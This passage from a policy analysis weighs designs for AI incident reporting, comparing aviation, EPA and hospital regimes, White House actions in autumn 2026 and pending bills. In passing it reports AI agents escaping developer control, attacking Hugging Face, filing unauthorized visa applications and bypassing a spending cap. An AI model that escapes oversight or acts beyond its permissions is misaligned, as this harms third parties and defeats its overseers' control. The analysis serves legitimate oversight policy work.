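Leniency from the FAA or the EPA is valuable because both agencies can impose serious penalties. The FAA can ground an airline, and the EPA excused GTE from a $2.38 million fine. No federal agency licenses AI developers, and many of the failures described earlier may not have broken any rule that a federal agency enforces. A waiver of federal penalties would therefore save a developer little. Developers have more to fear from private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, so a privilege like the one in medicine would protect them more. But hospitals' experience suggests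 that many companies won't rely on a privilege while courts disagree about what it covers.

Aviation also has the advantage that thousands of pilots use the same runways and types of plane, so one pilot's mistake is a useful warning to others. AI models change every few months, so a lesson about how one model behaves may soon be out of date. Lessons about how companies run their tests should last longer. One example is the need to check for unintended internet access, which was behind both Google's and Anthropic's breaches.

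An airline that flies with too few flight attendants knows which rule it has broken, but AI has few technical standards that clear. The federal guidance of October 2026 leaves each company to decide which control incidents are significant. Hospitals' safety organizations had standard forms and still couldn't combine their data, so an AI agency should expect to spend years improving its definitions.

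Trade secrets are probably a bigger obstacle for AI than for aviation, because airlines buy planes from the same few manufacturers and gain little by hiding that a part wears out early. Something like a safe table could help AI developers, because engineers could discuss a failure without giving rivals a document. The government would still need a way to learn what they said.

Removing names from reports protects a pilot much better than it would protect an AI developer. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train leading models, so a detailed report could easily reveal which company wrote it.

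The deadlines would be easier to copy. The EPA's 21-day deadline starts running when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so a company can't delay it by waiting for its lawyers to agree. OpenAI's report to Australia about the Medicare breach would have missed that deadline by more than a week. Anthropic's report to the State Department about the visa applications would have met it but missed the FAA's 24-hour one.

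The EPA's rule against repeat violations would work badly for AI. A developer that repeatedly lost control of its agents, as OpenAI did, might be protected only the first time. An agency that wants to learn why agents keep escaping needs the later reports too. The FAA's case-by-case approach would work better, but only if regulators can tell a developer that is still looking for a solution from one that has stopped trying.

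AI engineers could also report to a neutral body as individuals, as pilots do. NASA (2021) has discussed applying the pilots' system to other fields. There are enough AI engineers for a reporter to stay anonymous, at least when many people know about a failure. But pilots file partly to protect their licenses, and AI engineers don't have licenses. They are more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing confidential information, so the government would have to protect them from their employers.

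## How federal policy moved from warnings toward a safe harbor in autumn 2026

Between late September and early December 2026, the White House obtained a pledge from AI developers, warned them that they must report incidents, and then told federal agencies to encourage companies to report voluntarily. The leniency for voluntary reporting seems to be mainly for companies that hackers attack, so a developer whose own agent misbehaves may gain little from it.

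| Date | What happened | Whom it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Six companies sign an accord with President Trump | AI developers |
| October 9 | The Super Intelligence Force states that companies must disclose incidents immediately | AI developers |
| October 15 | The task force adopts its charter and starts work on a reporting system | AI developers |
| November 12 | The task force discusses incident reporting and legal relief | AI developers and critical infrastructure |
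| Mid-November | The task force recommends at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility | Federal agencies |
| December 7 | The White House issues a memorandum on voluntary reporting | Federal agencies |

None of these steps created a legal duty to report, and none protected a company from a penalty by itself.

### From a pledge to a warning

Before the Hugging Face breach, the administration had issued an executive order that authorizes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for AI models, according to a June White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The September accord also relied on cooperation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called it "morally binding". Courts don't enforce moral obligations, so a signatory that broke the accord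 would owe no penalty for that alone. The FTC might still act against it if it had made the public a specific promise and misled customers by breaking it.

The task force took a harsher tone on October 9, after Anthropic reported that its model had filed visa applications. "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models," it said, as quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). It also told companies to remedy "any and all harm" and said it would not tolerate late notification.

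Anthropic had come forward voluntarily, and the task force responded with a public warning. Other developers could see that reporting had earned Anthropic no obvious leniency. The warning about lateness could also discourage a developer that had just found a six-month-old escape in its logs, because its report would already be late. A developer that expected to be exposed anyway had more reason to report quickly.

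The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted a charter giving it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Of the report's three subjects, "model control and accountability" is the closest to the failures that developers had been disclosing.

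Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, got the job of building a reporting system for AI developers. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force's members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg.

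Developers that reported to the Defense Department, where Michael works, would probably not get the liability protection in the 2015 information-sharing law. He can avoid this problem by designing a system that another agency runs.

### Liability in place of new rules

While the task force was demanding reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the law already gave developers enough reason to be careful. They thought holding developers financially responsible under existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump went further, Eastland reports, and said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

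This approach has some appeal because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards that might be out of date within a year. Developers would also have a financial reason to prevent any harm they might have to pay for, including kinds that no regulator had thought of.

But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Courts also have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the company using the agent. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, said it is legally unsettled whether a developer has a duty to stop its models from contributing to harm.

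Liability also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about failures that only they know about. In October, the administration was asking developers to report failures while promoting liability, and it offered them nothing to offset the risk.

### What the task force recommended in November

At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Separately, Michael gave an update on the national standards being drawn up for AI developers, which would cover how they report safety incidents and exchange information on cybersecurity.

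Within days the task force had made its recommendation to federal agencies. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) relays a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By that account, the task force urged agencies to:

- give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith;
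- make reporting requirements clearer and less duplicative; and
- give operators of critical infrastructure stronger protection from punitive regulatory or administrative action.

An agency could show "flexibility" by waiving a fine, reducing it, or giving a company more time to meet a security standard. These options differ greatly in value to the company. In the earlier worked example, a waiver could make a confidential report cheaper than silence, but extra time to comply wouldn't save the developer any money if it still had to pay the fine.

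"Good faith" is just as open to interpretation. It would presumably exclude a company that lied in its report, but it's less clear whether it would exclude one that had known about a flaw since March and put off the repair until the summer. The EPA's Audit Policy has nine written conditions partly because companies want to know in advance whether they qualify.

The word "voluntarily" could also exclude some of the worst incidents, because those are the most likely to trigger a legal duty to report. If a listed company has to tell investors about a serious breach, its filing isn't voluntary. An agency could solve this by protecting companies that report earlier or in more detail than the law requires.

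The complaint about duplication is easier to assess. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. A company may have to report the same attack several times, using different definitions and deadlines. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the coming CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Simpler forms would save companies time without weakening enforcement, so this part of the recommendation is probably the least controversial.

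### Which companies the recommendation protects

Accounts of the November recommendation disagree about who would benefit. LeMagIT's French news story *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* ("AI: the United States wants to let the models play in peace", 2026) describes it as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software company Emergent, describes it as relief for AI companies that report incidents, but Newsroom America describes relief for companies "affected by AI-driven cyberattacks".

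The second reading is more likely. The argument about outdated standards concerns organizations defending against increasingly capable attackers, and the call for protection from punitive action names critical infrastructure operators. Reuters' account of the November 12 meeting also separates legal relief for those operators from the reporting standards for AI developers. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) likewise describes an effort to get critical sectors to report attacks.

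Regulatory relief also makes more sense for these companies. A power company that reports a breach risks fines from a federal regulator that enforces mandatory cybersecurity standards. Most AI developers don't have a comparable regulator.

In an invented example, a power company faces a $10 million fine and $1 million in damages after a breach, and there is a 30% chance that outsiders will discover the breach if the company stays silent. Silence would cost the company $3.3 million on average, so it would save money by reporting publicly if the regulator waived the fine, because it would then pay only the $1 million in damages. The developer in the earlier example faced the same fine but $40 million in damages, so even with the fine waived, reporting publicly would cost it $25 million more on average than staying silent.

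The wording could also cover AI developers, though, because a company that voluntarily reports a cybersecurity incident in good faith could be the one whose agent caused it. After the July breach, Hugging Face would have been an obvious candidate for relief. OpenAI could have argued that it qualified too, since it had found vulnerabilities that other companies needed to fix. An agency's response might depend on whether it saw the relief as a reward for candor or as help for victims.

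The recommendation, like the existing cybersecurity laws, is poorly suited to other AI failures. A company reporting unauthorized visa applications or a bypassed spending cap couldn't count on the recommended relief, even though the October statement had demanded disclosure of all incidents involving AI companies' models.

### The memorandum of December 7

In a memorandum on voluntary cyber reporting issued on December 7, the White House told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies must then take whatever lawful steps are necessary to encourage companies to share information with the government and one another.

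The memorandum also covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting. Agencies are supposed to propose ways to reduce the liability that companies can incur by reporting. Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report and strengthen their defenses.

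The press accounts differ on what the memorandum's 12 months refers to:

- Stan describes a year in which agencies are to encourage voluntary reporting.
- The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) similarly reports that the memorandum covers the next year.
- 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a Korean story that also relies on Bloomberg, reports that agencies have 12 months to prepare their measures.

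In the first two accounts, the year is the length of the program, while in the third it is a deadline. The instruction to review policies "immediately" fits the first two better, since an agency with a year to act has little need to start at once. For a company considering a report in January 2027, a deadline would mean that an agency could wait until December 2027 before offering any protection. If the year is the program's length, protection might begin sooner but could also expire that December.

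The memorandum directs agencies to look for ways to reduce liability. Until an agency adopts one, a company that reports has the same legal exposure as before. Under either reading, the memorandum does not give companies 12 months of immunity. That idea is closer to the November recommendation that agencies give companies at least 12 months of flexibility.

The memorandum is also more clearly about cybersecurity than about AI safety. Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, called it a message to "the owners and operators of our nation's critical infrastructure and other sectors", as quoted in The News International. "Other sectors" could include AI developers, but the reporting standards for developers that Michael discussed in November are a separate project.

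The News International describes the memorandum as a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew the 2015 information-sharing law. The memorandum could replace only a small part of that law, which bars some private suits over sharing and contains an antitrust exemption. Reuters notes that the law also protects companies that monitor their networks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. Agencies can promise not to bring antitrust cases over shared threat information, and the Justice Department and FTC issued a reassuring policy statement on this in 2014. But private companies can also bring antitrust suits and win triple damages, and only Congress can take away that right.

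### Whether companies had to obey the October warning

The task force told companies that they "must" disclose, but no general federal statute required it. Reuters describes the task force as a group of advisers, and advisers can't create legal duties for private companies. An agency can, but only with power that Congress has given it, and usually after publishing a draft rule and inviting comments.

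The Biden administration tried to base a reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

A developer might have to report a particular failure under the rules on crashes, medical devices or stolen data, but those duties existed before October 9. Even the government seems to have found it hard to say which laws apply. In November the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the government planned to publish an overview of the laws and regulations that apply to US AI developers, according to Newsroom America. The overview would have been more useful if the government had published it before telling companies what they must do.

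The warning still had practical force. The federal government buys a lot of AI, and officials can choose not to buy from a company they distrust. The FTC and Justice Department can also investigate a developer under existing law. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force, so a developer's lawyers would be unwise to ignore a warning from him just because it cites no statute.

### What agencies can promise

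A task force recommendation doesn't bind any agency. The president can order executive departments, such as Homeland Security, to review their policies, but has less control over independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the FTC. Congress designed these agencies to have more distance from the White House. They are run by commissioners with fixed terms, who vote on rules and major cases.

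In practice, these agencies may well follow the White House. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The following month he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, so commissioners who want to keep their jobs have reason to take a recommendation seriously.

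An agency can quickly announce that it won't seek fines from companies that meet certain conditions, but changing a regulation usually takes months or years. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, could decide not to pursue a company that files a breach disclosure late, but the four-day deadline would remain in its rules until the commissioners changed it. No agency can waive a duty imposed by Congress unless a statute allows it.

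An agency can also reverse its position. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil fine for a violation. If a company commits a violation in early 2027 and reports it during a year of flexibility, an agency would still have about three years to bring a case when the next president takes office in January 2029. The company could argue that it relied on the government's promise, but courts rarely hold the government to informal assurances. A careful company would therefore want a written commitment that the agency won't penalize a reported violation even after the year ends.

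Apple and Google faced a similar problem in January 2025, when a law made it illegal for them to distribute TikTok. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The companies still kept TikTok out of their app stores until February, when they restored it after reportedly receiving written assurances from the attorney general. The enormous potential penalties gave them unusually strong reasons for caution, but an AI developer or a hospital may also want a letter addressed to it before relying on a general White House policy.

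### Courts, states and private plaintiffs

Courts usually won't overturn an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, but a judge hearing a lawsuit brought by anyone other than the agency still has to apply the law as it stands.

Suppose a hospital breaks a federal security rule, criminals steal its patients' records, and the regulator waives the fine because the hospital reported the theft promptly. The patients can still sue under state law. In many states, they can cite the violation as evidence that the hospital was careless, and the hospital can't use the regulator's leniency as a defense. It may still be able to show that it acted reasonably on other grounds, including its quick response.

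Federal marijuana law has produced this kind of conflict. In 2017, while the Justice Department was largely leaving state-licensed marijuana businesses alone, a federal appeals court allowed neighbors of a Colorado grower to sue under federal racketeering law. The department's policy removed most of the grower's risk of prosecution, but it couldn't take away the neighbors' right to sue.

State attorneys general are also free to act, because a White House memorandum can't suspend state law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would have the same legal basis even if every federal agency had promised OpenAI leniency. Congress could override state law, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power, but a promise not to enforce federal rules doesn't override state law.

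Presidential memoranda also usually state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so a company whose regulator ignored the December memorandum probably couldn't sue to make the regulator comply.

### Whether leniency would help

The task force argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be outdated because AI has made attackers more capable. On this view, a company can take sensible precautions against new attacks and still break an old rule, and may hesitate to report a breach that would expose the violation. A senior official quoted in The News International said more reporting would help government and industry understand, prepare for and fix "both legacy and emerging threats".

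This could happen on the power grid, whose security standards have long allowed utilities 35 days to assess a new software patch and another 35 to install it or plan another way to reduce the risk. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, a utility might reasonably have its engineers fix the most exposed machines first and miss a deadline on less important ones. A regulator that fines the utility for missing the deadline discourages both that decision and an honest report about it.

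But standards can be outdated because they are too weak. A utility that took 100 days to assess an urgent patch would have missed a deadline that was already too generous. Its failure would look worse because attackers are faster now, and leniency would excuse carelessness. The argument about outdated standards therefore supports relief only for reporting companies that took different but sensible precautions.

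Companies that report attacks may also need relief because they are overwhelmed. Newsroom America relays reports that the security firms Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll have turned some victims away because demand for emergency help has risen so much. A victim that can't find outside investigators will struggle to repair its systems while answering several regulators. More time to file detailed accounts would help, and regulators could still fine the company later.

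Industry groups make the broader case for legal protection. Geller (2026) reports that electric utilities have joined other industries in urging renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law. The utilities know their legal risks well, but they would benefit from weaker penalties, so their support doesn't show that more reporting would make up for any loss of deterrence.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, opposes weakening liability while AI increases the danger to people's data. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* criticizes a Senate proposal that would limit major technology companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. The proposal goes further than the White House's policy, which leaves state enforcement intact. But part of EPIC's objection applies to both, because a company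 that expects fewer consequences has less reason to protect its customers.

Bessent and Sacks's argument that liability makes AI developers careful also raises doubts about leniency, although they weren't criticizing the November recommendation. If they are right, reducing liability should make developers less careful. The administration could answer that it is relaxing only regulatory penalties and leaving lawsuits in place. That answer would be weaker if agencies acted on the memorandum's request to ease liability and also asked Congress to limit lawsuits.

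Requiring companies to fix what they report is a useful safeguard, but a company that had ignored a warning for months could still escape a fine by making the repair late. Agencies could exclude companies that knew about a serious flaw and did nothing, which would protect deterrence but discourage companies from admitting how long they had known. An agency could instead offer such companies a reduced fine. The company with the buying agent would then pay something for waiting from March until the summer, but less if it admitted the delay than if it were caught.

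## Combining voluntary reports with mandatory duties

The White House policy of autumn 2026 depends on companies choosing to report. Congress could instead require reports of the most serious AI failures and use legal protection to encourage companies to report others. Under this *hybrid* design, a developer whose agent shut down a clinic's equipment and injured a patient would have to tell the government. If a safeguard had stopped the agent in time, the developer could choose whether to report, and the government would promise not to use the report against it.

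A duty to report works better when the law also protects the report. In the earlier worked example, a confidential report that the regulator had promised not to use cost the developer the same on average as silence. A fine for hiding failures would make reporting cheaper than silence. At a 30% chance of discovery, a $2 million fine adds $600,000 to the average cost of silence, and a fine of $2 million a day adds $18 million after a month. Without the promise, the fine would have to exceed $23 million before reporting became the cheaper choice.

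### Two versions of the design

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that neither mandatory nor voluntary reporting is enough alone. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It proposes a third channel, citizen reporting, for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. One federal authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies and organizations could adapt. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents, as investigative boards do in transportation.

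Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a way to compare possible systems. They identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
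| How far the risk has gone | A hazard, exposure to that hazard, a near-miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

In a review of nine industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare), few reporting systems pursued both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite design choices. Compulsory reports mostly concern serious harm and go to a regulator. Near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and systems meant for learning are usually run by agencies with no power to punish.

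The industries also tend to have several reporting channels, because no single group sees everything. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's 2015 estimate that the FAA hears about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Knowledge of an AI failure can be just as spread out. The developer has the agent's logs, a testing contractor may know how the network was set up, and the owner of the breached server knows what the agent took.

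### The proposals in Congress

Congress considered several versions of AI incident reporting in 2026:

- Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House. It would make reporting compulsory for developers of certain models. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (2026).
- Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, which would create a voluntary incident database. The Senate referred it to committee.
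- Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with a compulsory reporting rule. LegiScan listed it as pending in committee in September. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version.
- Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Their SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft on December 4, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
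- A House subcommittee included a reporting program for the Defense Department in its May 27 draft of the annual defense bill. Brown (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, wrote that the full committee would take up the draft on June 4.

Any of these bills that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Committee approval doesn't guarantee passage. In September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help Trahan and Warner more than Moran. The defense bill is the most likely to pass, since Congress passes one every year, but the final version often leaves out provisions from early drafts.

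The table compares four of the proposals, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | Moran | Warner | FRONTIER Act | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for the public | Unclear who must report |
| Threshold | Attempts to escape control, theft of model weights, dangerous capabilities, some near-misses | Events that materially increase the risk of harm or of an attack on the AI system | Loss of control, unauthorized access to weights, catastrophic harm, some deception | Actual or foreseeable unintended harm, or operating outside approved limits |
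| Deadline | 7 days, less if serious harm is imminent | None | 72 hours; 24 hours to police if death or serious injury is imminent | Unclear |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | NIST, working with CISA | New under secretary of commerce; state attorneys general on request | Official chosen by the defense secretary |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Only staff who need the report, plus those attorneys general | Procedures to protect sensitive and proprietary information |
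| Use against the reporter | Mostly barred | No bar | No bar in the reporting section | No contract penalty for the report alone |
| Feedback to other companies | None required | Public database that includes causes | Anonymized yearly summary for Congress and the president | Lessons shared |

### What to require and what to invite

A law that required reports only of serious harm would leave most failures to voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

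Moran's bill sets a much lower threshold. A developer would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access to a system, even if the attempt fails. The bill exempts behavior that a test was designed to provoke, as long as the model isn't in production and wouldn't behave similarly if it were. The bill would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California's law did not. The July FRONTIER Act would probably have covered it too. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's but includes any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt.

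Such a low threshold could produce too many reports. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and failed attempts are probably far more common. Moran's bill would require a detailed description of each one within seven days. It would also require reports on capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software, which the leading models probably already have. Wei and Heim warn that too low a threshold can overwhelm a reporting system. The Commerce Department could reduce the burden by letting developers report minor attempts in batches.

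Moran's treatment of near-misses is more promising. The bill requires a report of an event that nearly caused serious harm only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, such as luck or a third party's actions. Suppose an agent sends a hospital's machines a command that would have injured patients, but the machines happen to be switched off for maintenance. The developer would have to report that, which is sensible because only chance prevented an accident. Near-misses that a safeguard caught can go to the voluntary channel. Unfortunately, the bill's broad rule on attempts would make reporting many of those mandatory too.

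Companies exploit vague thresholds and loopholes in mandatory reporting rules. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that responded to unclear federal reporting rules by denying that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for defects it had denied. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies didn't report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the key. Kesari found in 2023 that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

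A hybrid law also needs a rule for failures that turn out to be worse than first reported. A developer might voluntarily report a near-miss on Monday and learn on Thursday that the agent had injured someone. If the voluntary report could then be used as evidence that the developer had missed a mandatory reporting deadline, its lawyers would advise against further voluntary reports. The law could avoid this by treating the voluntary report as an on-time first notice.

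### When the clock starts

Moran's bill gives a developer seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has happened. The July FRONTIER Act gives the developer 72 hours from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". The FRONTIER wording is stricter because a developer can't delay the deadline by failing to draw the obvious conclusion from those facts.

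This difference could have mattered on July 4, 2026, when OpenAI's engineers seem to have mistaken their agents' escape for a broken server. If they didn't believe they had lost control, the seven-day period in Moran's bill might not have started. But a regulator could argue that the compromised credentials the engineers found were enough to trigger the FRONTIER deadline, which would then have fallen on July 7, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report that day could have prevented the attack only if an official had read it quickly and asked what else the agents could reach.

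A short deadline produces incomplete reports. Wei and Heim suggest requiring a quick first notice for severe incidents and letting the company add details as it investigates. Moran's bill does this and requires the Commerce Department to design its rules for cases in which the company doesn't yet have all the facts.

### Who should receive the reports

A regulator can order a developer to fix a flaw, so it is the natural recipient of compulsory reports. But Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. The July FRONTIER Act would create this problem. The new under secretary would both receive incident reports and license the private organizations that assess developers' safety (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A serious incident could therefore suggest that the under secretary had licensed a poor assessor.

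NIST, Warner's choice, doesn't issue fines, but it is less separate from enforcement than NASA is from the FAA. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which both House bills would put in charge of regulating AI developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would also let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers might not voluntarily report failures to an office with that power.

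An independent body avoids these conflicts. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't regulate anyone. It lets outside parties take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim write that companies cooperate partly to get access to what the board learns. A similar board for AI could attract developers in the same way, since each would want to know how a rival's agent escaped.

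But independence doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. The federal railroad regulator copied the pilots' reporting system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Private databases also have trouble getting companies to contribute. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, not AI companies.

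An industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum may get the most technical detail, because its members' engineers understand one another's systems. But the government and the public learn only what the members choose to share. The forum also leaves out the many businesses that use AI agents but don't develop them.

Compulsory reports should go to a regulator, and voluntary ones to a body that can't punish the company. Having two recipients would be confusing for a company in the middle of an emergency, but a single point of contact could solve this. The Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and other emergencies and passes them to the right agency. An AI version would have to tell companies in advance which agencies would see which reports.

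### Keeping reports secret

Warner's bill provides confidentiality to "any affected party" and requires the public database to leave out the names of "those affected" unless they consent. This clearly protects a company that an AI agent has hacked, but it may not protect the agent's developer. NIST would have to identify the causes of each incident, including the AI system's role, and a reader could often guess the developer from that. The developer's only clear safeguard is that NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

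The July FRONTIER Act restricts reports to officials with a specific need to know, but lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI, so OpenAI would have to expect him to read whatever it filed.

Employees need a different kind of confidentiality. Wei and Heim found that fear of reprisal is a main reason individuals don't report, and that it can persist even when reports are anonymous. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July FRONTIER Act lets members of the public use its reporting channel but doesn't protect whistleblowers. An engineer who reported an escape could therefore lose their job. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but would not be required to review the engineer's.

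### Using reports against the company

Moran's bill gives developers the strongest protection. A report, and any material created only to prepare it, may not be "received in evidence, subjected to discovery, or otherwise used" against the developer in a lawsuit, prosecution or agency proceeding. The bill also bars governments at every level from using the information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against," the developer.

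There are three exceptions. Agencies may use a report to address a danger to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting rules. The developer also remains liable for the failure if someone can prove the case with "information obtained independently of the report", such as the developer's logs.

The protection also has some odd effects:

- It covers only the developer that submitted the report. If the developer blamed a testing contractor, someone suing the contractor might be able to use the report.
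- Read literally, it could stop prosecutors from using a false report to prove that the developer lied. The exception for enforcing the reporting rules might not help, because the bill punishes violations with civil fines. Prosecutors used Cruise's false report against it, and a new law should leave them able to do the same to an AI developer.

In return for this protection, the bill requires more information than California's law. The report must include when the developer discovered the problem and any safeguard failure it knows about. A company would be much less willing to report these details if a plaintiff could read them. Wei and Heim cite a survey by Harper and Helmreich in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery.

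The reporting section of the July FRONTIER Act instead relies on fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. In the worked example, a confidential report that led to the full fine cost the developer $7 million more than silence. At a 30% chance of discovery, it would take 24 days of violation for the expected fines to make up the difference, and longer if the government charged less than the maximum.

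Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. If Congress passed it alongside a reporting duty with no protection, developers would have to report their failures to state attorneys general just as those failures became easier to sue over.

Warner's bill preserves privilege for voluntary incident reports but doesn't stop anyone from using them in court. The bill does protect companies from lawsuits for sharing information ("No cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court"), but only under a separate program on foreign threats to AI systems. A developer that skimmed the bill could easily think it had immunity for reporting an escape by its own AI agent.

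The Defense Department proposal protects people who report in good faith from losing government business. According to the text Brown quotes, they are not, "on the basis of that report alone, subject to adverse contract action". The word "alone" weakens this protection, because if a test confirmed a flaw that a contractor reported, the department could cancel the contract on the basis of the test. The quoted clause also doesn't mention lawsuits or fines.

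### Getting the lesson to other companies

Moran's bill would collect the most candid reports, but it doesn't require the government to tell other developers what it learns, so a developer whose system has a flaw that another company reported might never hear about it. The Commerce Department would have to inform congressional leaders of urgent reports within 48 hours and could share reports with other agencies.

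The yearly summary in the July FRONTIER Act would go to Congress and the president, starting in January 2028. It would combine incidents and leave out anything that could compromise a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The summary could therefore easily omit which safeguards failed and why, which is what other developers most need to know. Many of the lessons would also arrive months late.

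Warner's public database is better designed for learning from failures. NIST would group reports of the same incident, identify its cause and prioritize widely used systems and those in critical infrastructure. But because companies wouldn't have to report and would get little protection if they did, the database might contain mostly incidents the public already knew about. Congress could fix this by combining Moran's protection with Warner's database, provided NIST published only the technical lesson and removed details that identify the developer.

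### Liability for a model's unintended actions

The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If that means liability regardless of how careful the developer was, the rule's effect on reporting would depend on what a report would reveal.

The worked example can show this with some added assumptions. The developer still faces a $10 million fine, $40 million in damages and a 30% chance of discovery, and the agency waives the fine if the developer reports publicly. Suppose that under ordinary negligence law, a careless developer's report would prove its carelessness, but victims who discovered the failure without a report could prove carelessness only half the time. A careful developer would win every negligence suit.

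| | Average cost of silence | Cost of a public report |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developer, negligence law | $9 million | $40 million |
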